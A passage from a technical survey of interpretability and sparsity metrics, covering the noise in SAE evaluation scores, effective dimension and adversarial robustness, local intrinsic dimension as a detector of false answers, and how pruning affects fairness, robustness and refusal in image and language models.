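Automated interpretability scores also depend on how researchers produce them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, July 2026) varied four parts of the process: the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. They compared the effects of these changes with the effect of switching between three SAE designs.

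For all four kinds of score tested in both language models, the four choices together caused more variation than the SAE design did. In one kind, the judge predicts how active a latent is on each token. For Pythia-160M, the random draw caused 59% of the variation in that score, and the SAE design caused less than 7%.

The size of these effects depends partly on which options the researchers included. One text collection was computer code, and a latent may well be easier to describe on code than on Wikipedia. But the scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less plausible.

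The averages were fairly steady. For Pythia-160M, the average score for telling active texts from inactive ones stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. However, the ranking of individual latents varied between random draws. For three of the four kinds of score, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another only about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions had much less effect for most scores.

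This is compatible with the variation of only 0.5% in Chanin's audit, which averaged over 1,000 latents. If each latent's score typically moves by 0.1 between runs, and the movements are independent, the average moves by about 0.1/√1000, or 0.003. Averaging doesn't help a researcher who picks the ten best-scoring latents to study or use for steering, because that choice depends on individual scores.

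### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons between very different SAEs are the most reliable. In Chanin's tests of two designs, differences in reconstruction error were about 14 times as large as the fluctuations during training. The differences were five to seven times as large as the fluctuations for the 113-dataset probing test, but less than twice as large for automated interpretability. Different metrics also tended to rank these SAEs similarly, with an average correlation of 0.44. For the four similar SAEs, the average correlation was 0.08, so the choice of metric could largely determine which one ranked first.

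Showing a small improvement to an existing design therefore takes several training seeds, even if the difference exceeds the evaluation noise in the table. For example, a gain of 0.01 on the larger probing test is more than a new evaluation seed would normally produce, but a new training seed might reverse it. Average automated interpretability scores are comparable only if the texts, sampling method and language models are the same, so a difference between two papers' scores is weak evidence about their SAEs.

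Claims about a single latent need the most support. The latent should reappear in SAEs trained with other random seeds, and its description should hold on a new sample of texts. Failing to find a latent is even weaker evidence than finding one, because another run on the same data might have found it.

Reconstruction error is the easiest of these numbers to reproduce, but it can be low in every run even when the features are wrong.

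## Does effective dimension track robustness or truthfulness?

Effective dimension does not reliably track robustness or truthfulness. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network harder to fool, raises the effective number of features in some networks and lowers it in others. Local intrinsic dimension, a related measure for single answers, seemed to identify false answers in 2024, but it did little better than chance in a 2026 test on newer models.

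### How overlapping features could help an attacker

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong answer. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still gets right when somebody attacks them this way. In adversarial training, developers attack the training examples and train the network to classify the altered versions correctly.

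Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition makes such attacks easier. Suppose an attacker can change each input feature by at most 0.01 and wants a layer to register "law" where there is none. If the law direction is at right angles to all the others, the attacker can raise the law signal by only 0.01. If the directions of 300 other features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the law direction, changing all 300 features by 0.01 adds another 300 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.3.

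On ordinary inputs, few of those 300 features are active together, so the network can filter out the interference by requiring a minimum signal. An attacker activates many of them at once, so their combined interference exceeds that minimum. In a deep network, the attacker can do this again at each layer.

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, a network with less of it would be easier to interpret and harder to fool, and one number could indicate both. Adversarial training should then reduce superposition.

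### Evidence from toy networks and ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy networks that compress 100 known features into 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often features were active, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network and compared the damage with that done to a network without superposition.

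Vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with superposition. An appendix reports a correlation of about 0.99, but only for an attack designed by Elhage and colleagues, which targets one output feature at a time. Under the more general attack in the main experiments, vulnerability dipped sharply when networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and often made networks more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

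Gorton and Lewis then tested versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy. At the same L0, the error was lower for the more robust versions. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features, so it is weak evidence about how much those features overlap.

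They also counted the latents that each image activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 before an attack, 351 after a strong multi-step attack, and 128 after a weaker one-step attack. In the earlier stages, the attacks raised the number by 3% to 39%. On 15 September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected an error in the plotting code that had exaggerated the differences in the original graph. The remaining increase fits the hypothesis, but an SAE trained on ordinary images might also need more latents for other kinds of unusual image. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

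These experiments show that robustness training can change a proxy for superposition in a real network. They don't show that changing superposition affects robustness, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet-18. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers toy models and a newer type of image model, concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. Attackers exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in some networks that may not be superposition.

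### Adversarial training can raise or lower the feature count

Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with their effective number of features, F, and found that adversarial training did not always reduce it.

The first test of F used 100 toy networks that compress 20 known features into five neurons. F estimated from SAEs alone had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. F therefore ranks these networks well, but a high correlation doesn't show that the counts themselves are right.

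Because F also depends on the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity penalty, they used four latents per neuron and a penalty of 0.1 for every network in the adversarial experiments. That penalty had been strong enough to make F level off in their test with growing dictionaries.

The comparison may still be unfair even with identical settings. Doubling a layer's activity has the same effect on SAE training as halving the penalty, and a weaker penalty can raise F. If adversarial training changes the size of the activity, F could change for that reason alone. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activity before training SAEs on it, but Bereska and colleagues' list of SAE settings doesn't include this step.

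The main experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Bereska and colleagues varied the number of classes, the width of the network and the strength of the attacks used in training. The table compares F after adversarial training with F in the same kind of network without it.

| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on F |
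|---|---|
| Small networks, 2 classes | Rises to as much as twice the baseline |
| Small networks, 3 classes | Often rises with weak attacks, then falls with strong ones |
| Small networks, 10 classes | Falls by up to 60%, most in early layers |
| One hidden layer of 8 neurons, digits | Falls for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons, digits | Rises, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
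| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rises to as much as four times the baseline |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, deep layers | No longer rises |

Harder tasks lowered F and wider networks raised it. Clothing, which is harder to classify than digits, gave a lower F with the same number of classes. The number of classes alone doesn't determine whether F rises or falls, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and F still rose in the deep layers of the full-width ResNet-18.

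Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks can become robust in two ways, one that raises F and one that lowers it. Suppose a classifier relies on four equally active features, so F is 4, and an attacker can easily change two of them. A wide network with a simple task has room to add four features that are harder to change, which raises F to 8 and makes the network harder to fool because the attacker must change more features at once. A narrow network with a hard task has no spare room, so it may become harder to fool by dropping the two fragile features, which lowers F to 2.

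This explanation fits the overall pattern, but Bereska and colleagues did not check which features the networks gained or lost. It also doesn't account for some of their results, such as the rise and fall with three classes. They related F to the strength of the attacks in training, not to each network's robust accuracy, so even the clear trends do not show a correlation between F and robustness.

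The same idea might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. ResNet-18 may have little spare room for ImageNet's 1,000 categories but plenty for CIFAR-10's ten. The two teams also measured different things. F ignores the directions of the latents, so it can rise even if the overlap that attackers are thought to exploit does not.

F also changes for reasons unrelated to attacks. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered F by up to half and reduced accuracy. In a network learning a form of arithmetic, F dropped sharply when the network stopped relying on memorised answers and began to solve new problems. A fall in F alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has become more robust, less accurate or better at generalising.

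Bereska and colleagues give two conflicting values of F for one layer of Pythia-70M, 5,600 and 10,000. They did not attack this language model, so these values are not evidence about robustness either. The higher value has more support, since they also write that the layer has 20 times as many features as its 512 neurons.

### Dimension inside the network and dimension of its inputs

Variance-based measures can also rise with robustness. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) counts how many directions account for 95% of the variance in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, which has 512 neurons. The count was 12 for an ordinary network and 143 for an adversarially trained one. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, but it agrees with the rise in F that Bereska and colleagues found in deep layers.

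Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found the opposite relationship with a different kind of dimension. They measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat":

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Adjust its pixels until the network is more than 90% sure that it shows a cat.
3. Repeat this with many other noise images.
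4. Calculate the participation ratio of the finished images.

CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a network with 0% robust accuracy and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. If the region of images a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into it. In a simplified calculation, spreading such a region over all 3,072 dimensions cut the average squared distance to it from about 500 to about 50.

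Some of this correlation may come from the procedure, which stops as soon as the network is confident. For an easily fooled network, the finished images are therefore still mostly noise, and noise varies in nearly every direction. Salvatore and colleagues also tested a model that matches images to text. The images it matched to a string of random letters had about the same dimension as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

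The two findings are compatible, because a robust network can use more directions internally while accepting a narrower range of images as cats. Lower dimension means more robustness when it describes the set of images accepted as cats, but not when it describes the network's internal representations, so anyone reporting either dimension has to state which one they measured.

A claim that effective dimension tracks robustness also has to specify the attack. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 45 small digit classifiers against three kinds of attack. One group lost the least accuracy under the attack it was trained against, but its internal activity changed the most under medium and large attacks. Its accuracy held up because the attack was weak, lowering an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage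 points, compared with 23.2 for another attack of the same nominal size. The paper did not measure effective dimension, but its result shows that a correlation between any internal measure and robust accuracy could change with the choice of attack.

### Local intrinsic dimension and false answers

Researchers have also used dimension to judge single outputs. They use the neighbour method to estimate local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions the data have around one point.

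In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) expected false answers to have a higher local dimension than true ones. They reasoned that a true answer resembles natural text, while a false one mixes the patterns of a human-written question with patterns the model invents. They recorded a middle layer's activity at the last token of each answer and calculated the local dimension from its 500 nearest neighbours among other answers to the same set of questions. This method requires no answers labelled as true or false.

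On four sets of questions, the average AUROC was 0.746 for Llama-2-7B and 0.764 for Llama-2-13B. AUROC is the chance that a random false answer gets a higher value than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best competing method, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times, scored 0.694 and 0.736.

The way researchers decide which answers are true can inflate such scores. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, as measured by a score called ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that ROUGE tends to mark long answers as false even when they are correct. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes a correct paragraph about Paris, the overlap is small. A language model acting as judge agreed with people much better than ROUGE did on a set of 200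 answers, including many on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed.

The same paper tested effective rank as a detector of false answers. Its average AUROC was 0.765 for both models when ROUGE was used to label answers as true or false, but fell to 0.638 and 0.611 when a language model judged them. Effective rank was also strongly correlated with answer length, at 0.76 and 0.80. It was only slightly better than answer length alone in a version of the test where the models first saw five sample answers, scoring 0.678 and 0.697 compared with 0.671 and 0.693.

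*The Illusion of Progress* did not test local intrinsic dimension, but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did, on the same two models and five sets of questions. It counted answers that exactly matched the reference as true and used a language model to judge the rest. The table gives the average scores from all three papers.

| Paper | Measure | Models | Basis for truth labels | AUROC |
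|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension | Llama-2 7B and 13B | ROUGE | 0.746, 0.764 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Effective rank | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | ROUGE | 0.765, 0.765 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Effective rank | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Language model | 0.638, 0.611 |
| Wang and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Exact match or language model | 0.530, 0.558 |

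On the three sets of questions that both teams used, local intrinsic dimension scored 0.71 to 0.78 in 2024 and 0.50 to 0.55 in 2026, so different questions can't explain most of the drop. The labels may explain part of it, although Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other criteria for truth. The models also differ. Llama-3.1 often kept writing after it had answered, and cutting each answer off after its first sentence raised the measure's score from 0.530 to 0.584, which is still low.

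Wang and colleagues found a better use for intrinsic dimension. They calculated it for all answers together at each layer, chose the layer where it first reached a real peak, and trained a small classifier on that layer's activity with 9,000 labelled answers. The classifier scored 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral. It learned to recognise false answers from the labels, and intrinsic dimension only helped to choose the layer. Choosing the layer by the classifier's error on held-out examples worked as well for Llama (0.725) and nearly as well for Mistral (0.846).

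### Unusual is not the same as false

Intrinsic dimension may respond more to how unusual a text is than to whether it is true. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that a prompt's intrinsic dimension rose when they shuffled its words and was strongly correlated with surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under the model. Unusual text and false text often overlap, since a model may produce odd text when it hasn't learned the answer. But surprisal is low for a popular misconception and may be high for a correct answer about an obscure subject.

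A measure of unusualness can still be useful in safety work. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a prompt's intrinsic dimension at every layer. The classifier could help separate malicious prompts from harmless ones before the model answered, and it was competitive with a similar classifier based on the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The signal also appears in image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that faulty images had a higher local dimension than correct ones, and that local dimension separated them better than two other measures did. But its performance depended heavily on the noise level at which the researchers measured it, and the comparison used the best level.

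None of these tests used inputs or outputs designed to fool the detector. An early detector that used local intrinsic dimension to identify adversarial images also looked promising, but later attacks defeated it.

### Comparing answers and comparing models

A high local dimension can indicate that an answer is false, but a model with a higher average local dimension is not necessarily less truthful. As Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, its accuracy on two sets of questions improved and the average local dimension of its answers tended to rise. At two points where accuracy dipped, the average dimension also dipped. The researchers suggest that the model's internal activity was becoming richer.

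True answers can have a lower local dimension than false ones within each model even when the more truthful model has the higher average. Suppose that in one model true answers have a dimension of 10 and false ones 12, and half the answers are true, so the average is 11. After more training, true answers have a dimension of 14 and false ones 16, and 80% are true, so the average is 14.4. A cut-off of 11 set on the first model would reject every answer from the second.

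Estimates of local dimension also depend on how researchers calculate them. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the average estimate ranged from about 6 to 30 as they changed the number of neighbours and the number of comparison answers. A local dimension of 12 therefore means little by itself. Local dimension can help rank answers from one model at one layer if the settings and comparison answers stay the same, but researchers still need to check the ranking against answers known to be true or false.

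## Is a model fairer or more reliable when it uses fewer, or more varied, features?

Using fewer features, or more varied ones, does not in itself make a model fairer or more reliable. A short list of features makes a bad feature easier to notice, but its length doesn't show whether it contains one. Setting some of a trained model's weights to zero usually makes the model less robust, with some exceptions, and can raise or lower its fairness scores.

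### A pneumonia test with one feature

A shortcut feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on watermarks showing which hospital had treated the patient.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were pneumonia cases, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. Its AUROC was 0.861, so it usually ranked a patient with pneumonia above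 one without. The rule worked because about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the others.

This rule uses one feature, anyone can read it, and it does well on the pooled data. But it gives every patient in a given hospital the same score, so it doesn't separate the ill patients from the others there. At a third hospital its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

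Anyone who reads the rule can see that it uses nothing from the lungs. The feature count doesn't show this, because a rule that used only cloudy patches in the lungs would also have a count of 1. Even knowing which feature the model uses isn't enough to tell whether it should use it. The hospital is informative about risk, which would be useful for deciding where to send antibiotics but not for diagnosing a patient. Finding out whether the rule is wrong for its purpose requires medical knowledge or X-rays from other hospitals.

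A neural network can take the same shortcut less visibly. When Zech and colleagues trained one on the pooled X-rays, its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower on each hospital alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH) than on the two together, which suggests that recognising the hospital contributed a lot to the pooled score. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

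To test this explanation, the researchers chose training samples that differed only in the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better at the original hospitals but not in Indiana.

Other medical models have had similar problems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Some models for collapsed lungs seem to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so they do best on patients who have already been diagnosed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older model whose AUROC was 0.940 on X-rays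 with drains and 0.770 on those without. The newer model they tested had a much smaller gap, with 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. However, three of the five images they inspected had a drain that was missing from the labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Pruning and rare groups

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, usually so that it takes less compute to run. The pruned network may still use as many features as before, and it may be no simpler to explain, whereas training small language models with sparse weights does make them simpler to explain. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but not its computation.

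In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to classify ImageNet photographs. They counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
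| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

This kind of test would flag about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by chance, so the result at 30% is weak evidence of uneven damage. The results from 50% upwards are much stronger evidence. Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

The images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed were also harder for people. Participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage from pruning was on images with no clear right answer. Pruning also made the networks less reliable on distorted images. Compared with the unpruned network, accuracy at 90% pruning was 8% lower on images with altered brightness and 40% lower on images with one kind of speckled noise.

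A year later, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, compared how pruning affected different groups of people. They trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training data and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but errors rose more for some groups than for others. The table shows the error rates before and after pruning, calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

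| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, but labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond, but missed | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The best-known result is the error rate in the top row, which rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and doubled among older men, from 1.1% to 2.3%. But the rate of missed blond hair rose by 40% for women and only 8% for men, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both. So whether pruning hurt men more depends on which kind of error matters.

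The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, so the largest disparity existed before pruning. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) also found that unpruned networks can exaggerate biases in their training data. Comparing a pruned model with the unpruned one shows what pruning changed, but the unpruned model may itself be unfair.

### Language models after pruning

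*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) was an early broad study of compression and trustworthiness in language models. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), the study found that the effects of compression differ considerably between aspects of trustworthiness such as fairness, toxicity and robustness.

Newer results are consistent with earlier ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested 18 pruned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All 18 scored lower on robustness than their unpruned originals, but 12 scored higher on fairness.

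The largest rise in fairness came from removing half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with one method, which badly damaged the model. Its fairness score rose from 36% to 72%, but its ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%. Some of the fairness questions test whether a model favors one group over another. A model too damaged to answer consistently may favor neither, which would raise its score without making it fairer in any useful sense.

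The same level of sparsity can also harm a model to different degrees. Lin and colleagues compared two patterns that each set half the weights to zero. One removes two weights from every block of four, and the other removes four from every block of eight, which leaves more choice about which weights to keep. The stricter two-of-four pattern gave a lower overall score in all six comparisons.

Rath and Maliakkal used questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. The right response is that nobody can tell. Random guessing would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time. The table shows results for Wanda, a pruning method that keeps weights that are large and receive strong signals. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

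| Model | Measure | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Stereotyped answers | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| | Perplexity | 8.9 | 13.1 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Stereotyped answers | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| | Perplexity | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Stereotyped answers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| | Perplexity | 4.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 |

When Wanda pruned 50% of Mistral's weights, the model's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its stereotyped answers rose by 84%. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the rise in stereotyping. Rath and Maliakkal overgeneralize when they conclude that the methods that best preserve a model's general ability are the most dangerous for fairness. At 50% pruning, Wanda hardly changed the share of stereotyped answers in the other two models. In Phi, removing the smallest weights instead raised that share to about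 a third.

At 70% sparsity, Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time, answered that nobody could tell 33.7% of the time, and chose the other person 33.1% of the time, which is what random guessing would produce. Before pruning, Gemma rarely named anyone, but when it did, it chose the stereotyped person about 92% of the time. Pruning therefore made it give many more stereotyped answers while removing its preference for them. Mistral at 50% sparsity is a clearer case of prejudice, because it chose the stereotyped person more often than the other two options combined.

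Tests with short multiple-choice answers may also understate the damage from pruning. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that pruned language models often perform well on tasks that don't involve writing text but fail when they have to write it. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested written summaries of product reviews and political tweets, where a fair summary represents opposing opinions in proportion. Fairness generally fell as they removed up to 40% of the weights. A pruning method they designed to protect fairness did better than most others and sometimes improved on the unpruned model.

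Pruning can weaken a model's refusals too. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links the loss of safety to a change in the direction in a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse. This direction changed drastically in pruned models but not in quantized ones, which store all their weights less precisely. Lin and colleagues also found that quantization did less harm than pruning.

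### When pruning helps

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) found that moderate pruning made simulated robots more resistant to attack. They trained networks to control the robots while an attacker slightly falsified the readings the networks received. The best balance between normal performance and performance under attack came at 30–50% pruning for two robots and 50–70% for a third. Pruned networks performed 1.1 to 1.6 times as well under attack as unpruned networks, which had also been trained to resist attacks. For one of the robots, robustness collapsed above 50% pruning.

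The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its theorem supports. Pedley and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much an attack can reduce reward, based partly on the sizes of the weights in each layer. Setting a weight to zero never raises this limit, but it can still increase the attack's actual effect, up to that limit.

For example, suppose a network sends an input x along two routes, multiplies it by 5 on one and by −5 on the other, and adds the results. The output is always 0, so an attacker can't affect it by changing x. If pruning removes the −5 route, the output becomes 5x, and any change to x changes the output by five times as much. Yet the part of the limit that depends on the weights falls from 10 to about 7.1.

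The limit also applies only to the gap between performance with and without an attack. A network with all its weights at zero has no gap, because its output doesn't depend on its input and it performs equally badly either way.

Pruning can also target harmful behaviour directly. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights linked to unsafe outputs, which made the model more likely to refuse without weakening its command of language. These gains come from which weights were removed, so reaching the same sparsity by another method might not produce them.

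Robustness doesn't generally rise or fall steadily with sparsity. *SAFE* (2025) describes image classifiers trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Under one pruning method, accuracy fell until 80% of the weights had been removed, rose sharply to 79% at 90% sparsity, and dropped to 77% at 95%. Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Understanding Robustness Lottery* that some pruned networks handle distorted images better than the originals, while others are more brittle. They cite earlier work that attributes the brittleness to particular pruning methods rather than sparsity itself.

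### Would more varied features be safer?

A model that uses several different features may be safer than one that relies on a single shortcut, but networks don't necessarily learn several, even when they are available. The tendency to learn the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones is called simplicity bias.

The usual way of training a classifier can encourage it to rely on an easy feature. Each example pushes the network's output toward the right answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. With two possible answers, p is about 0.5 at the start of training. If the network quickly learns an easy feature, such as a hospital watermark, p may rise to 0.99 on most X-rays. On those X-rays, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so training pushes the network fifty times less strongly to learn what pneumonia looks like.

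One remedy is to train several classifiers together and penalise them for relying on the same features. One may then learn to use the watermark and another the appearance of the lungs. But both may be equally accurate on familiar data, so somebody still has to work out which to trust or collect data that distinguish them.

Variety helps most when the extra features are sound and their errors are unrelated. Suppose three features each give the right answer 80% of the time, and a model uses the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the model is right about 90% of the time. But if two of the features are shortcuts that become no better than coin flips at a new hospital, the model is right only 65% of the time there, compared with 80% for the sound feature alone. At the old hospital, the model's accuracy and the variety of its features would have been the same whether or not two of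 them were shortcuts.

The pneumonia network may be a real example. If it had used only the hospital, its AUROC within each hospital would have been 0.5, but it was 0.805 and 0.733, so it must also have picked up other information about patients. Using more than one kind of feature did not stop its performance from falling in Indiana.

Some training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts. Jabbour (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to diagnose heart failure using X-rays mostly from older patients. Networks can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, and these tended to use it as a clue to the diagnosis. Transfer learning, which starts from a network trained for something else, raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 on patients for whom age was a less useful clue. This result supports changing which features a network relies on, but it doesn't show that greater variety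 caused the improvement.

Pruning results suggest another way variety could help. Hooker and colleagues (2019) propose that a large network uses much of its spare capacity for features that matter on unusual images. If so, pruning could reduce variety where it is most needed. The larger losses on distorted images fit this idea, although they did not measure feature diversity.

### Few features against varied features

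A model can sometimes become sparser without losing variety. If five of its features are nearly identical, removing four of them loses little information. Once the near-copies are gone, removing more features also reduces variety.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) show this conflict in an ImageNet classifier. They replaced only the trained network's final layer, which scores each class using a weighted sum of 2,048 features. The new layer used only about 20 to 30 features per class. They then measured accuracy with only the ten most heavily weighted features for each class, and again with only the rest.

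| Final layer | All features | Top ten only | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

With the sparse layer, a person who studies ten features per class has seen most of what drives the decision. With the ordinary layer, the top ten account for much less of the decision, but the model can use other features if those fail. A score that rewards sparsity would favour the sparse layer, while one that rewards variety might favour the ordinary layer. Neither score would show whether the ten features are shortcuts. Removing features is also a harsher test than moving the model to a new hospital, where some features may still work.

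### Finding bias and removing it

Supporters of sparse models can reply that a short list of features is useful because a person can look through it and find bias, and that nobody should expect the feature count itself to detect it. Wong and colleagues provide good evidence that people can find bias this way.

In one experiment, people saw pictures of five features that a model used to recognise an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They then had to choose which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; guessing would have given 33%. Since they didn't know the class, they couldn't answer from general knowledge.

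A sparse final layer also helped Wong and colleagues find a flaw in a language model that detects toxic comments. An earlier version had treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, so its developers trained a new version to correct this. Wong and colleagues fitted the sparse layer to the new version and looked at the words that activated the few features it used. The model no longer treated identity words as evidence of toxicity, but it now treated them as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. They made up 43% of the words shown for the features that marked a comment as harmless.

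The researchers tested what they had read by adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments. The sparse model then classified the comments as non-toxic 74% of the time, and the model with the ordinary final layer did so 62% of the time. As in the apartment experiments, a readable model had therefore helped the researchers find a flaw, which also existed in the original model but was much harder to see by inspecting its final layer.

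However, only the final layer is sparse. Each of its features comes from a dense network and may combine a valid cue with a shortcut. People also have to be able to recognise the shortcuts. A chain-link fence is obviously irrelevant to recognising a baseball player, but a doctor might see no significance in a subtle difference between X-ray machines.

The evidence that sparsity makes bias easier to remove is weaker. Wong and colleagues found that they could correct more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors by setting a single feature to zero for the misclassified image. This helps explain a known error but doesn't yet repair the model, because switching the feature off for every image could spoil correct predictions. A repair can also introduce new bias, as when the toxicity model's developers removed one bias and created the opposite one. Anyone who deletes a suspicious feature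 therefore still has to measure the errors for each group.

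## How should these numbers be reported beside accuracy?

A feature count is useful only beside an accuracy figure, because anyone can lower the count by accepting a worse model. For example, a model that gives the same answer for every input uses no features. Accuracy can also mislead without a count, because an image classifier built on enough meaningless concepts can be as accurate as one built on real concepts. Researchers should therefore compare accuracy at equal counts, or counts at equal accuracy, and say how they counted features.

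### Reading an accuracy and sparsity frontier

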